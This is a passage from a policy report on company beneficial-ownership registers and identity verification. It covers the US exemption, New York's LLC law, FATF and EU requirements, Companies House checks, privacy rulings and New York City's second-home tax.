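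ArentFox Schiff's *Governor Hochul Veto Keeps New York LLC Transparency Act Limited* reproduces the governor's reasons for the veto. She wrote that the state had meant to match the federal requirements without adding to them, and that the bill would now create a duty that federal law did not. Because of the veto, the New York law that took effect on 1 January 2026 covers only LLCs formed outside the United States. The law firm Buchalter (2025) points out that even these can avoid filing by setting up a subsidiary LLC under US law.

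The District of Columbia has gone further than any state, requiring companies since 2019 to disclose anyone who owns at least 10% of the business or controls it. California, Maryland and Massachusetts considered laws modelled on the federal Act, but as of December 2025 only New York had passed one.

FinCEN also lost a narrower source of ownership data, a rule that required reports when companies or trusts bought certain homes without a mortgage. According to Davis Polk's *FinCEN suspends enforcement of real estate reporting rule*, the rule took effect on 1 March 2026, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on 19 March.

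When a company becomes a customer, its bank must still ask who owns it, so the information exists in thousands of separate files. FinCEN says it will revise that duty too.

### Pressure from FATF and the European Union

The US is moving away from an international standard that it helped to write, the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 24 on company ownership. Under a 2022 revision, countries should either have a public body hold ownership information or use an equally efficient alternative. The information must be adequate, accurate and up to date, and countries must have a risk-based way to verify it.

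FATF failed the US on this recommendation in 2016 and raised the rating in 2024, after the Corporate Transparency Act came into effect. The exemption removed much of the reason for the upgrade. FATF can't fine a country, but it publishes its ratings and can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them.

In its 2018 evaluation of the United Kingdom, FATF noted that Companies House lacked verified information. Spotlight on Corruption expects the register to be a key focus of the next evaluation, in 2027. By then, identity checks on directors will be routine, but the UK will not yet have extended them to everyone who can control a company.

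The EU's anti-money-laundering package, most of which applies from July 2027, requires the bodies that keep ownership registers to verify what companies submit, both on submission and afterwards. These bodies must also be able to inspect a company's premises. Two of the three designs already give registrars a person to check, but the new duty concerns owners, who do not have to appear before anyone.

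Directive (EU) 2025/25 requires every member state to have an administrative body, a court or a notary check a company's founding documents before registration, which rules out a system like Colorado's. It also creates an EU company certificate and a digital power of attorney, and lets a company set up a branch or subsidiary in another member state without submitting the same documents again. Member states must apply the changes from August 2028.

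Reusing documents saves honest companies money, but it makes mistakes more harmful. If one country's registrar accepts an invented director, authorities in the other 26 could rely on the entry without seeing the evidence behind it. The power of attorney should help establish whether a person may act for the company, which identity checks don't show.

None of these measures sets a test for AI-made evidence. The new EU anti-money-laundering regulation does mention AI, but in connection with banks that use it to make decisions about customers. A 2019 EU directive is more practical because it lets countries require online applicants to appear in person if an official suspects they have falsified their identity. A notary who suspects a live face swap on a video call could therefore respond without being certain of it.

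A general duty of accuracy has an advantage over a rule about AI because it covers a forged licence whether it was made in Photoshop or with an image model. But the duty is vague, so a registrar can comply by running a weak camera check. The rules would be stronger if they also made registrars measure how many forgeries their checks miss, as NIST does for identity services in the United States.

### The burden on small companies

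Treasury's case for the exemption rests on the burden to small firms. At one hour per report and $30 an hour, the first round of reports from the 32 million companies would have cost about $960 million. Owners who paid a lawyer or had a complicated company structure would have spent much more.

Poor drafting can make the burden worse. New York's law originally required every LLC to identify the person who filed its formation papers and give that person's current address and the number of a valid identity document. Because LLCs there date back to 1994, a company could have needed the driving licence number of someone who had died.

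Exempting small firms, the usual way to reduce paperwork, would also exempt shell companies, because they have no staff and no sales. Congress instead exempted large operating companies, because they are already visible in other ways. Asking each company for less is more promising, for instance by no longer collecting details of the person who filed the papers, or by having owners confirm existing details once a year.

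Identity checks burden people as well as companies. Most customers in the Companies House survey found its process straightforward, but that is little evidence of how it works for people without a passport or driving licence. These people can have good reasons to own a company, and a rule that accepted only chip passports would exclude them. Registrars can offer in-person appointments or accept confirmation from a professional who has known the applicant for years.

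### Who may see the data

Privacy objections concern either what neighbours, journalists and criminals can look up or what the state may collect at all, and the two need different answers.

In November 2022, in a case about Luxembourg's register of beneficial owners, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a requirement in an EU directive that countries open such registers to any member of the public. The court found that public access seriously interfered with private life and the protection of personal data, and that the fight against money laundering did not justify this. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed public access. Under the newer EU rules, authorities and banks can see the data, and so can people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime.

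The ruling did not prevent countries from collecting or verifying owners' names, so it is not an argument against verification. New York reached a similar compromise before its law took effect. Jones Day's *New York's LLC Transparency Act* (2024) explains that the first version would have made owners' details widely available. Governor Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature limit access mainly to government agencies and people with a court order.

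If a register restricts access, suppliers can't use it to avoid fraud by checking who owns a customer, and outsiders can't point out false entries. The UK still publishes details of people with significant control over companies, but keeps their full birth dates and home addresses private.

The Buckeye Institute (2026), an Ohio think tank, makes the broader objection that the US Act is surveillance of small business owners. Keeping the reports confidential doesn't answer that, because the institute distrusts the government itself. The Eleventh Circuit replied that the reports contain little information and serve a legitimate purpose. Leaks are the more practical worry. For five months, the flaw in WebFiling exposed details that Companies House keeps off the public record.

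A registrar can reduce the damage by keeping less data, as Companies House does when an agent sends it a passport number but no copies of documents. For some purposes it would be enough to record the method and date of a check, but then nobody could re-examine a document that turned out to be AI-made.

### Criminals who move elsewhere

Stricter checks may also push fraud toward paid front directors or places with weaker rules. For example, Buchalter reads New York's law as letting a foreign company escape it through a subsidiary, but does not count how many companies have done so.

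The same possibility weakens the argument of the Republican attorneys general that ownership data should be left to the states. A Delaware LLC can trade in Colorado, buy a flat in New York and open a bank account in Texas. If one state verified owners and the other 49 did not, the strict state would mostly inconvenience its own residents. That is a reason for a national minimum standard, which Congress could set without creating a federal database, leaving the states to run the checks.

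A check can still be useful even if it pushes fraudsters to register elsewhere. A fraudster who forms a company abroad must explain to a bank why a local plumbing business belongs to a foreign firm. Banks can also treat the choice of a lax register as a warning sign, though many honest companies register in Delaware too.

### What reliable data is worth

Companies House cites an estimate that verifying every identity on its register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year, counting only the benefit of greater transparency. The register received 16 billion searches in 2025, according to Spotlight on Corruption, so the estimate works out at 1.3p to 2.5p a search. That seems reasonable for information that a lender might use to approve a loan, although many of the searches are probably automated.

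The costs look modest in comparison. If seven million people each spent half an hour on the check, and their time was worth £20 an hour, the total would be £70 million, most of it a one-off. That excludes agents' fees, enforcement and the cost of running the service. The benefit is less certain, because the estimate dates from October 2024, more than a year before the duty began, and is based on everyone being verified. About 10% of companies had still not complied in November 2026. Nobody has yet measured how much fraud the checks have prevented.

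Incomplete ownership data can make a tax hard to apply. In 2026 New York City introduced a tax on luxury second homes, which officials expected to raise $500 million a year. *NYC homes hidden behind LLCs complicate pied-à-terre tax rollout* (Brand, 2026) reports that the city sent notices to about 17,000 addresses and found that trusts, LLCs or other entities owned more than half of them. A home can be exempt if its occupant has a majority interest in the LLC that owns it, but the city's finance department told a court that it lacked the information to work out whether such a home was the real owner's main residence.

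The city needs to know who currently holds the majority interest in each LLC, so verifying the manager's identity would not solve its problem. According to Business Law Today, the city asks an LLC that buys or sells property to name all its members on the transfer tax return, but the members can change after the sale. The federal rule would have required companies to report such changes, but FinCEN exempted domestic companies.
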